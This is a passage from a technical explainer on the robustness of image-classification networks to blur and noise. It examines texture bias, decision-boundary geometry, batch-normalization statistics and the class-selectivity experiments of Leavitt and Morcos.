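They then used a program to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes mostly intact but made texture useless for telling classes apart. After training on the repainted images, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. Training on both repainted and original images lowered mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, with large improvements on every type of distortion except zoom blur and brightness changes.

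One result doesn't fit the texture explanation, which this evidence otherwise seems to support strongly. The network trained only on repainted images was more vulnerable to blur than the ordinary network, even though relying less on texture should help most with blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. A network can therefore classify by shape and still depend on fine detail, because it needs edges to find the shape.

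The gains on other distortions may not come from a preference for shape either. Repainting also makes the training images much more varied, which could help by itself. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) cites a training method that increased the preference for shape without improving robustness to common distortions.

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s, all trained only on ImageNet but by different methods. They measured each network's preference for shape and its accuracy on images with only low or only high frequencies, relative to its accuracy on clean images. Preference for shape had no consistent relationship with robustness. Relative accuracy on low-frequency images had no meaningful correlation with robustness across all 48 networks, but had a moderate one when they excluded networks trained on adversarial images.

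Networks that could classify some of the high-frequency images tended to be more robust, the opposite of what the fine-detail explanation predicts. The benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point, and even the best network classified only 9% of these images correctly.

These results are strong evidence against any single preference as a general explanation of robustness, but weaker evidence about blur and noise in particular. The robustness score averaged accuracy on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and a set of difficult but undistorted photographs. It also used raw accuracy, so a network that is better at everything scores higher, which may explain part of the correlation with high frequencies. Yin and colleagues tested a narrower claim more directly, by changing the training or the input of one network design and checking which distortions it then handled better.

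Noise can also harm a network at frequencies where it doesn't affect human recognition. Gavrikov and Keuper describe earlier work by Subramanian and colleagues, who added noise at one range of frequencies at a time. People were affected only by noise within a band about one octave wide, where the highest frequency is twice the lowest, while the band for networks was considerably wider. When Gavrikov and Keuper tried to predict a network's robustness from the width of its band, they again found many exceptions.

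### How close is the nearest mistake?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. A network divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. Adding noise moves the point, and the network makes a mistake if the point ends up on the wrong side of a boundary.

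Ford and colleagues asked how far away the boundary must be if one knows how often noise causes a mistake. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the clean image. Gaussian noise moves the image in every direction at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary matters. This component is itself a Gaussian random number. Its standard deviation is σ, the same as that of the noise on a single pixel value, however many pixels the image has. The error rate p is the probability that this number is larger than d:

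p = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image when the noise has σ = 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away. The noise moves the image much further, typically by σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. Here that is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The network correctly classifies the image after 99% of random changes of this length, but a change about 170 times shorter is enough to cause an error if it points straight at the boundary. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, the shorter change would alter each by about 0.15 of one brightness level out of 255.

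By the same formula, errors increase as the noise gets stronger. With the boundary still at 0.23, the error rate is 12% at σ = 0.2 and 27% at σ = 0.38, the harshest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. A real image has boundaries with many other classes around it, so its total error rate can be much higher.

Real boundaries are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula still worked well. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest misclassified image using the gradient attack described earlier, strengthened by taking many small steps instead of one. For most images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the one predicted from the noise, both for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained on noise. The network trained on adversarial images deviated most,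 with boundaries further away than predicted.

For one picture of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 led an ImageNet network to answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the boundary with that class is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found an image labelled "miniature poodle" at 0.189. When the attack could target any class, it found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. So the formula can be accurate for a boundary that noise sometimes crosses and still miss a closer one in a direction that noise rarely takes.

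The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for boundaries of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share p of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of a misclassified point. In the example with 1% errors, this distance is 0.23. A flat boundary keeps the mistakes as far away as possible for a given error rate. The theorem does not guarantee that the clean image is also this close to a mistake.

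This suggests that average-case robustness to noise and worst-case robustness should increase or decrease together. Leavitt and Morcos's results are hard to reconcile with that, since their networks with less selective units did better on distorted images and worse on adversarial ones. The results don't strictly contradict it, because their average covered distortions besides noise and because decision boundaries can curve. Ford and colleagues also found an exception, a network that became more robust to small adversarial changes but not to noise after training on adversarial versions of handwritten digits.

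The explanation works less well for blur. Blur moves an image in a direction that depends on what the picture shows, so the formula for random noise doesn't apply. If training on adversarial images pushes boundaries away in every direction, it should still help with blur, but the evidence is mixed. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, Gaussian blur lowered the accuracy of a network trained this way by 5 points and that of the ordinary network by 24, though the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images was only 87%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the ImageNet-C blurs, and it made more errors than the ordinary one.

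Even small differences in the structure of noise can greatly affect accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise, and it classified 57% of images correctly under the benchmark's harshest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was only 10% on the official files, which contain the same noise with light JPEG compression, though people can hardly see the difference. The network had apparently learned to handle noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression disrupts that independence.

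Geometry also doesn't explain why training puts the boundaries so close to the images. One possible reason is that networks rely on fine detail. If a faint high-frequency pattern strongly affects a network's scores, adding a little of that pattern can move an image to a boundary.

### Shifted statistics inside the network

Most convolutional networks designed since 2015 use batch normalization, which rescales every unit's responses to a standard range and makes training faster and more stable. It usually comes between a filter and the ReLU. If z is the filter's output at some position, batch normalization replaces it with

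ẑ = γ (z − m)/s + β

where m is the mean of the unit's outputs, s is their standard deviation, and γ and β are two numbers that the network learns. During training, the network calculates m and s from the batch of images it is currently processing. Afterwards it uses stored values, averaged over the training images, so that its answer for one picture doesn't depend on which other pictures arrive with it.

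The stored values suit clean pictures but are wrong for many distorted ones. In the row of eight pixels from the first section, for example, the outputs of the edge filter have a standard deviation of 35 when the row is sharp, 18 after Gaussian blur, and 73 with shot noise in dim light. Batch normalization would divide by 35 in all three cases.

Suppose a unit's normalized responses to clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and later layers treat a response above 2 as a sign that a feature is present.

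| Images | Standard deviation after normalization | Share of responses above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2.3% |
| Noise doubles the spread | 2 | 15.9% |
| Blur halves the spread | 0.5 | 0.003% |

Noise makes the feature seem present seven times as often as it should be, and blur makes it almost disappear. Every later layer then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

A simple remedy is to run some distorted images through the network and recalculate m and s for every unit, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This needs no labels and no retraining. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, did this separately for each type and severity of distortion in ImageNet-C. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its accuracy on distorted images rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 networks they took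 from a standard software library improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE.

The method works with surprisingly few images. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, used 32 and raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 48.7%. With fewer images the new estimates become unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mixed them with the stored ones:

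m = N/(N + n) · m(stored) + n/(N + n) · m(new)

Here n is the number of distorted images, and N sets how much weight the stored value keeps. The variances were mixed in the same way. If N is 16 and n is 1, the stored value keeps 16/17 of the weight. Even a single distorted image lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) to 71.4.

Other measurements also suggest that the shift in statistics contributes to the errors. Benz and colleagues found that m and s were nearly the same across batches of clean pictures, and across batches of noisy ones, but differed more between clean and noisy batches. The statistics therefore depend mainly on the distortion and hardly at all on what the pictures show. Schneider and colleagues found that distortions which moved the statistics further from their stored values generally caused more errors, especially among distortions of one family, such as the blurs.

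Distortion lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 37 points on average, and new statistics recover 11.5 of them, a little under a third. Some of the remaining loss comes from damage that rescaling cannot undo. In the dim, noisy row of pixels, the four false edges were at least twice as strong as the real one, and dividing every response by 73 instead of 35 would not change that.

The explanation also can't apply, at least in this form, to networks without batch normalization. The four networks that Dodge and Karam tested didn't use it, and all four failed under blur and noise. In Vasiljevic and colleagues' tests, the strongest defocus blur lowered top-5 accuracy by 30 points for VGG-16, which doesn't have batch normalization, and by 27 points for a ResNet, which does.

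Schneider and colleagues made a closer comparison with newer networks. Group normalization calculates its means and variances from each image, so it has no stored values that could be out of date. Fixup uses no normalization and relies on carefully chosen starting weights. The table gives the mCE of each version.

| Version | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, stored statistics | 76.7 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
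| Batch normalization, new statistics | 62.2 | 59.1 | 58.0 |
| Group normalization | 72.4 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| Fixup | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

Networks without stored statistics are only slightly more robust than networks with uncorrected batch normalization, and less robust than networks with corrected statistics. This suggests that stored statistics are not the main problem. Corrected statistics may also help because they come from many images with the same distortion, and so give the network information about that distortion that a single image may not provide. Correcting the statistics therefore suits a car driving through an hour of fog better than a photo website where every upload has a different fault.

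The benefit also disappears in networks trained on much larger collections of images. With new statistics, the mCE of ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone improved from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, its mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and that of a larger version got slightly worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. A collection that size presumably contains many blurred and noisy pictures, so the stored statistics may already allow for them. These networks still make many errors on distorted images, and those errors need another explanation.

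Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, cites a study by Bao and colleagues of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. As distortions became more severe, CLIP's internal descriptions of different pictures became more alike, both within a class and between classes. This resembles the effect of blur on the single unit above and would make classes harder to tell apart. Mild blur may do little harm to vision-language models in practice. Erol blurred 100 images that two of these models had both handled correctly, and each model then got 3 wrong, though with so few images the true error rate could easily be twice as high.

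## What is class selectivity, and how can it be raised or lowered?

A class-selective unit responds more strongly to one class than to others. In the extreme case, it responds only to one class, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos claim that less selective networks cope better with blur and noise. Testing this claim requires a way to measure selectivity and a way to change it.

### The selectivity index

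Researchers usually measure class selectivity with an index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. For a convolutional network, the calculation has three steps.

1. For each test image, average the unit's map over all positions, after the ReLU. This gives one number per image.
2. Average these numbers over all images of the same class. This gives one number per class.
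3. Take the largest class average, μmax, and the mean of all the other class averages, μ−max, and compute

SI = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max)

Responses after a ReLU are never negative, so the index ranges from 0, for a unit with the same average response to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. Researchers add a tiny constant to the denominator so that a "dead" unit, which never responds, scores 0.

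If a unit's average response is 0.8 to the class it responds to most and 0.2 to the other classes, its class selectivity index is (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6.

Now suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a unit always responds with 1 to five of them and 0 to the other five. Any of the first five can count as the best class, so μmax is 1. The unit's average response is 1 for four of the remaining nine classes and 0 for the other five, so μ−max is 4/9. The index is (1 − 4/9)/(1 + 4/9), or about 0.38.

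That is a low score for a very useful unit. Its response halves the number of possible classes, which provides exactly one bit of information. A perfect cat unit, with an index of 1, provides only 0.47 bits on average, because nine times out of ten it only rules out cats. Four units that each respond to a suitable set of five classes can tell all ten classes apart, a task that takes nine single-class units.

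Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their experiments contain an example of it. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization. Units in the networks with batch normalization were much less selective, but their responses carried more information about the class.

The index can also overstate how selective a unit is for a class. A unit that responds to ten cat pictures and to no other images, even of cats, gets the maximum score of 1.

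Selectivity is generally higher in deeper layers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, divided ResNets of three sizes into four blocks of layers each. After training, the average selectivity index was between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two blocks, about 0.4 in the third and about 0.7 in the last.

### Cat neurons and ablation

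Selective units attracted attention because they are easy to interpret. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, list "cat neurons" and "sentiment neurons" among the well-known examples, along with the "Jennifer Aniston neurons" of neuroscience. A unit can respond only to cats without helping the network recognise them, although its selectivity may suggest that it does. Meta AI (2020) compares such a unit to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it.

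One way to test a unit's importance is to ablate it, which means setting its response to zero for every image, and then measure how much worse the network performs. Morcos and colleagues did this one unit at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. The early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing the others.

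Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy on individual classes and got a different result. They trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, then removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so it can be easy to miss in the overall figure.

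For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, accuracy on the worst-affected one would probably fall somewhat by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units. Removing a mixture lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a single unit did. Removing more selective units caused larger losses in single classes but smaller losses overall.

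These results are compatible because selective units matter for a few classes each, and overall accuracy depends little on any one of them. Other ablation studies also gave mixed results. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), removing many units together gave some evidence that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

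Ablating a unit may have little effect even if its job is essential, because other units may do the same job. Ablation also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all, because it removes units only after training.

### A penalty or reward for selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead. They added a term to the loss, called a regulariser:

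loss = −log(p) − α · μSI

The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The new term is the network's average selectivity, μSI, multiplied by a number α the researchers choose. For each batch of training images, the training program does the following.

1. It runs the images through the network and calculates every unit's selectivity index from that batch alone.
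2. It averages the index over the units in each layer.
3. It averages these layer averages to get μSI.
4. It subtracts α · μSI from the cross-entropy and adjusts the weights to lower the result.

The last step works because the index is differentiable, so training can change it in the same way as the ordinary loss.

Averaging within each layer first keeps deeper layers, which usually have more units, from dominating the overall average. If one layer has 64 units with an average index of 0.2 and another has 512 units with an average of 0.6, μSI is 0.4. Averaging over all 576 units would give 0.56. The regulariser leaves out the output layer, whose units have to be selective because each one represents a class.

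A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of 0 leaves only the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Suppose the cross-entropy is 2.00 and μSI is 0.35. With α = −1, the loss is 2.35, and lowering μSI to 0.22 reduces it as much as lowering the cross-entropy by 0.13. With α = +1, the loss is 1.65, and making units more selective can lower it further.

The index is only a rough estimate during training because each batch contains few images per class. Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet in batches of 4,096 images, or about 20 per class, and ResNet-50 in batches of 1,400, or 7 per class. After training, they recalculated the index on the whole test set. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) specifies that these test images were clean, so a network's reported selectivity describes how its units respond to undistorted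 images.

### Effects on clean accuracy

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starting weights for each value of α, but only five for ResNet-50. ResNet-20 is a small network designed for CIFAR-10, and their VGG-16 is a slightly altered version with batch normalization.

| Network | Images | Change in average selectivity | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 (α = −1) | 51.6% to 53.6% |
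| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 (α = −3) | no significant change |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet | lowered | up by about 1 point |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | down by about 2 points |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | divided by 5 | down by 0.5 points |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | down by about 1 point |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | raised (α = +5) | 51.6% to about 25% |

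Raising selectivity did harm much sooner than lowering it. For ResNet-18, even the smallest positive value tested, α = 0.1, significantly reduced accuracy.

This is good evidence that these networks can classify clean images well with far less selectivity than they normally learn. The evidence that normal selectivity is harmful, as the paper's title suggests, is weaker. Accuracy rose only on Tiny ImageNet, and many regularisers improve accuracy somewhat by reducing overfitting, so the gain may not be specific to selectivity.

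The effect also depends on the layer. In an earlier version of the paper, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied the regulariser to only three layers at a time. Lowering selectivity in the first three layers improved ResNet-18 and made little difference to ResNet-20. Lowering it in the last three layers improved ResNet-18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet-20 worse. Selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

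### Selectivity early in training

If networks don't need selective units, it is odd that they learn them. To find out why they do, Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training set). Selectivity rose sharply in every block during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell quickly in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

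They then penalised selectivity in the first three blocks with α = −20, a much stronger penalty than Leavitt and Morcos had found networks could tolerate. When the penalty started at the beginning of training, accuracy suffered and had not recovered after 60 epochs with the penalty still on. When the penalty started after one epoch or later, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one. When the penalty applied only to the first four epochs, accuracy recovered by about epoch 20. Rewarding selectivity early in training didn't help.

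Ablation gave a similar result. In the first and third blocks, removing the most selective units did more damage early in training than later, although removing random units did even more damage at every stage. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units are a crude shortcut that a network uses at first and then largely stops relying on. In support, they found that early and late layers responded to images in similar ways during the first few epochs, so class information in an early layer could pass almost directly to the output.

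The shortcut explanation is plausible but unproven. With α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, almost as much as the cross-entropy of 6.9 from guessing among 1,000 classes. A penalty that large might disrupt the start of training whatever it penalised. Comparing it with an equally strong penalty on some other property would help to settle this. With α = −1, applying the penalty from the start of training made little difference, which agrees with Leavitt and Morcos's results for mild penalties.

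### What else the regulariser changes

Changing α gives stronger evidence about cause and effect than comparing networks that happen to differ in selectivity. Batch normalization, for example, lowers selectivity but also changes how a network trains, so a difference between networks with and without it could have many causes. In Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, the networks have the same design, training set and training procedure, and only α differs. If accuracy changes consistently across 20 random starts, α is the cause. Unlike ablation, this method also lets the network learn another solution.

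But the researchers set α, and selectivity is only one of the things that α can affect. Leavitt and Morcos checked several others.

A network could lower the penalty by spreading its response to cats over several units, so that no single unit is very selective but a weighted sum of them is. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation of the units' responses that gave the highest selectivity. Even this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty does more than spread selectivity across units. In the last two convolutional layers, though, the maximum hardly changed.

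Leavitt and Morcos also compared networks using a measure that ignores rotation and rescaling. For all but the weakest penalty, the responses of penalised ResNet-18s differed more from those of ordinary networks than from one another. This supports the view that the selectivity was not just hidden, but it also means that the regulariser changed other aspects of what the networks learned. They accept that penalised networks may reach different solutions from ordinary ones.

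Rewarding selectivity left many units in ResNet-20 dead, which by itself could lower accuracy. When Leavitt and Morcos replaced the ReLU with a version that lets through a small fraction of each negative input, no units died, but large positive values of α still sharply lowered accuracy. At α = 0.7, ResNet-20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, but most of its units still responded to more than 80% of images, so they had not simply become silent for most images.

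Some networks with α between −2 and 1 also trained more slowly, taking about 51 epochs to reach 95% of their best accuracy, compared with about 35 for an ordinary ResNet-18.

The change in clean accuracy is the side effect that most complicates tests on blurred and noisy images. A ResNet-18 trained with α = −1 is 2 points more accurate on clean images than an ordinary one, so it could be more accurate on distorted images and still show a larger drop in accuracy.

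## Does lower class selectivity make a network more robust to blur and noise?

Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with different values of α, which sets how strongly training penalises or rewards class selectivity, and then measured their accuracy on distorted images. The less selective networks were more accurate, but the gain was small, and they still got most of the distorted images wrong.

### The experiment

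As in their work on clean accuracy, Leavitt and Morcos used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 20 copies for each value of α (five for ResNet-50). They tested the copies on Tiny ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C.

ResNet-18's accuracy on distorted pictures rose from 13.5% with no penalty to 17% at α = −2, which is about a quarter more correct answers but only 4% fewer wrong ones. Judging by the selectivity at α = −1 and α = −3, the networks at α = −2 were probably about half as selective as usual.

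Lucky starting weights can't explain a gain of 3.5 points. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), the average score of four ordinary ResNet-18s on the blurs and noises of Tiny ImageNet-C had a standard error of 0.16 to 0.57 points, depending on the distortion. With 20 networks that varied as much, the standard error would be 0.07 to 0.25 points.

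Leavitt and Morcos plot the individual distortions but give no figures for them in the text. However, they count how many types of distortion improved, which is enough to work out the minimum number of blur and noise types that did. The last column below shows this minimum, assuming that every type that failed to improve was a blur or a noise.

| Network | Test images | Types that improved | Blurs and noises that improved |
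|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet-C | 15 of 15 | 7 of 7 |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet-C | 14 of 15 | at least 6 of 7 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10-C | 14 of 19 | at least 4 of 9 |

(The 19 types include the four spare ones, which add one noise and one blur.)

For the two networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, lower selectivity clearly went with better accuracy under both blur and noise. The ResNet-20 result is much weaker. If selectivity had no effect and accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall for each type of distortion, it would rise for 14 or more of 19 types about 3% of the time, compared with about once in 33,000 for 15 out of 15. Even these odds overstate the evidence, because the distortions overlap, so improvements on four types of noise are weaker evidence than four independent improvements.

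### Allowing for clean accuracy

Because the penalty also improves ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images, Leavitt and Morcos also divided each network's accuracy on distorted images by its accuracy on clean ones. They report that this ratio was still higher for less selective networks.

The published averages for ResNet-18 agree with this. The table gives a range for α = −2, where clean accuracy was between that of ordinary networks and the peak at α = −1.

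| | No penalty | α = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 51.6% | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| Distorted accuracy | 13.5% | 17% |
| Ratio | 0.26 | 0.32 to 0.33 |
| Drop, in points | 38.1 | 34.6 to 36.6 |

Raw accuracy, the ratio and the drop all favour the less selective networks, which is reassuring because these measures can easily disagree. The ratios and drops don't measure the effect of corruption alone because, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, Tiny ImageNet-C is made from different pictures than Tiny ImageNet's own test set. Part of the 38-point drop may come from harder pictures, but this should affect all values of α about equally, so it matters little when comparing them.

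Effective robustness, the distance above the trend for ordinary networks, would be a stricter test. Nobody seems to have fitted that trend for Tiny ImageNet-C, but two networks give a very crude version. The ordinary ResNet-18 in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* had an accuracy of 57.7% on clean images and averaged 18.9% on the seven blurs and noises. It beat the unpenalised network above by 6.1 points on clean images and 5.4 points on distorted ones, or about 0.9 points for each point of clean accuracy. On that trend, an extra 2 points of clean accuracy would add about 1.8 points on distorted images, half of the gain at α = −2. This estimate could be far off, because it uses only two networks and compares an average over seven distortions with one over 15. It does show that dividing by clean accuracy may not be enough.

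Lowering selectivity never improved ResNet-20's clean accuracy, so its gains on 14 types of distortion can't be explained by the network becoming better in general. But ResNet-20 also had the least consistent gains of the networks.

The advantage was less uniform in the earlier workshop version of the paper, where accuracy on distorted images, divided by clean accuracy, improved for 12 of 15 distortion types. Since only three types did not improve, at least four of the seven blurs and noises did.

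In the normalised results, networks with very high selectivity also had a high ratio of distorted to clean accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to a floor effect rather than robustness, because these networks are already so close to guessing on clean images that distortion can't make them much worse.

Guessing could plausibly explain the result for the most extreme networks, but it works less well for milder ones. Guessing on Tiny ImageNet is right 0.5% of the time, so clean accuracy would have to fall to about 2% for guessing alone to produce a ratio of 0.26, the same as an ordinary network's. At α = +5, clean accuracy was still about 25%, so guessing accounts for a ratio of only 0.02. Another possibility is that a very selective network learns to recognise only the easiest pictures, and that these are still easy when blurred or noisy.

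The evidence that raising selectivity harms robustness is weaker than the evidence that lowering it helps. Raising selectivity lowers accuracy on both distorted and clean images, and the ratio of distorted to clean accuracy doesn't fall steadily.

### Does robust training lower selectivity?

If low selectivity helps make a network robust, then networks made robust in some other way might also be less selective. Leavitt and Morcos tested this with AugMix, which lowered selectivity, but only by about as much as a penalty of α = −0.1 to −0.2.

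(Their text introduces AugMix as a method for improving worst-case robustness. This is almost certainly a slip for average-case robustness. AugMix is a defence against ordinary distortions, and *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) uses it as one.)

The direction of the change supports the hypothesis, but its size suggests that selectivity plays a minor part. A penalty ten to twenty times as strong, α = −2, improved ResNet-18 by only 3.5 points. AugMix gains far more in other tests, such as about 9 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, although the networks and images differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, if a small reduction in selectivity were the main reason AugMix works, the much larger reduction at α = −2 should have helped far more than it did.

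The test also doesn't show whether lower selectivity causes the robustness. Training on varied images may make units respond to more classes and make the network robust without either change causing the other. One could check this by training with AugMix while using a small positive α to keep selectivity at its usual level. If the network were still as robust, the drop in selectivity would not be the cause.

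Batch normalization lowers class selectivity, yet a ResNet-50 with it is slightly less robust than one with no normalization. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that lower selectivity makes a network more robust, since batch normalization's out-of-date statistics could hide a benefit from lower selectivity.

### Does spreading class information dilute the damage?

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that low selectivity might help because it spreads the evidence for a class across many units, so a disturbance in any one of them matters less. In a selective network, the evidence that a picture shows a cat is concentrated in a few units, and a distortion that disturbs those units can change the answer.

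This resembles taking the average of many measurements, and the mathematics of averages shows when it works. Suppose that n units carry the same signal, and that noise in the picture adds a random error with variance σ² to the response of each one. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two units. The variance of the sum of all n responses is then nσ², from the units themselves, plus n(n − 1)ρσ², from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

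σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Units averaged | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 4 | 0.25σ² | 0.48σ² |
| 16 | 0.063σ² | 0.34σ² |
| 64 | 0.016σ² | 0.31σ² |

If the errors are independent, 64 units reduce the typical error (the standard deviation) by a factor of eight. If their correlation is 0.3, the factor is only 1.8, and adding more units cannot bring the variance below 0.3σ². These numbers are illustrative, because the 0.3 was not measured in a ResNet and real units don't all carry equal signals.

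Some correlation is hard to avoid, because units in the same layer look at the same pixels. If the pixel noise is independent and equally strong everywhere, the errors of two filters at the same position have a correlation of

ρ = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

before the ReLU, where w₁ and w₂ are the filters' weights written out as lists. Take a filter that subtracts the left pixel from the right one in two neighbouring rows, and another that does so only in the upper row. Their weights are (−1, 1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 0, 0), so ρ = 2/(2 × √2), or 0.71. Two units that detect nearly the same thing make nearly the same errors. Filters that detect unrelated patterns can have a correlation of zero, but they also respond to different parts of the evidence.

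Correlated errors are sometimes harmless. If one unit responds most to cats, another responds most to dogs, and noise raises both activations equally, then a later layer that subtracts one from the other removes the noise and keeps the signal. But training only on clean images doesn't specifically favor weights that cancel noise.

A less selective unit usually also carries a weaker signal, which the assumption of equal signals leaves out. For example, if a unit responds with 0.8 to cats and 0.2 to everything else, and noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the two responses is 0.6, or 2 standard deviations. If that unit is replaced with 64 units that respond with 0.55 to cats and 0.45 to everything else, each has a selectivity index of 0.1 instead of 0.6, and its two responses differ by only 0.1.

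If the errors are independent, the average of the 64 has a standard deviation of 0.0375, so cats stand out by 2.7 standard deviations, and spreading the information has helped. If the correlation ρ is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.167 and cats stand out by only 0.6, so spreading has made the network much worse. Dilution can therefore help or hurt, depending on how much signal each unit keeps and how correlated the errors are. Testing the dilution argument would require measuring both quantities in networks with high and low selectivity.

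The argument barely applies to blur. Averaging reduces errors that differ at random from unit to unit, but for a given picture and kernel, blur changes each unit's response by a fixed amount, and units that depend on fine detail all change together. If blur halves the peak responses of 64 edge filters from 100 to 50, as it did in the row of eight pixels, their average also falls to 50.

The effect of noise is also partly systematic, because noise tends to raise a unit's average response after the ReLU. Averaging over units doesn't remove an error that goes in the same direction in all of them.

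ResNet-18 became more robust to every type of blur, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. Less selective networks may spread class information over units that respond to different spatial frequencies, so blur would weaken some units and spare others. The benefit would then come more from not relying on one kind of unit than from averaging. Alternatively, the penalty may work by changing which features the network learns, and lower selectivity itself may not help with blur.

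### How much weight the result can bear

The low baseline is probably the biggest limitation. The unpenalised ResNet-18 classified only 13.5% of distorted images correctly, and other ordinary networks do considerably better on the same benchmark. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored between 19.4% and 22.6% on the three noises and between 14.2% and 19.5% on the four blurs. In *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), a baseline network with only its final classifying stage fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet averaged 27.8% over the whole benchmark, about twice the unpenalised ResNet-18's score.

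The choice of training recipe therefore seems to have a larger effect than setting α to −2. Leavitt and Morcos compared networks trained with the same recipe, so this doesn't cast doubt on the effect they found. But a method that improves a weak network may not improve a strong one. For example, correcting the batch-normalization statistics gave no gain in networks trained on Instagram pictures.

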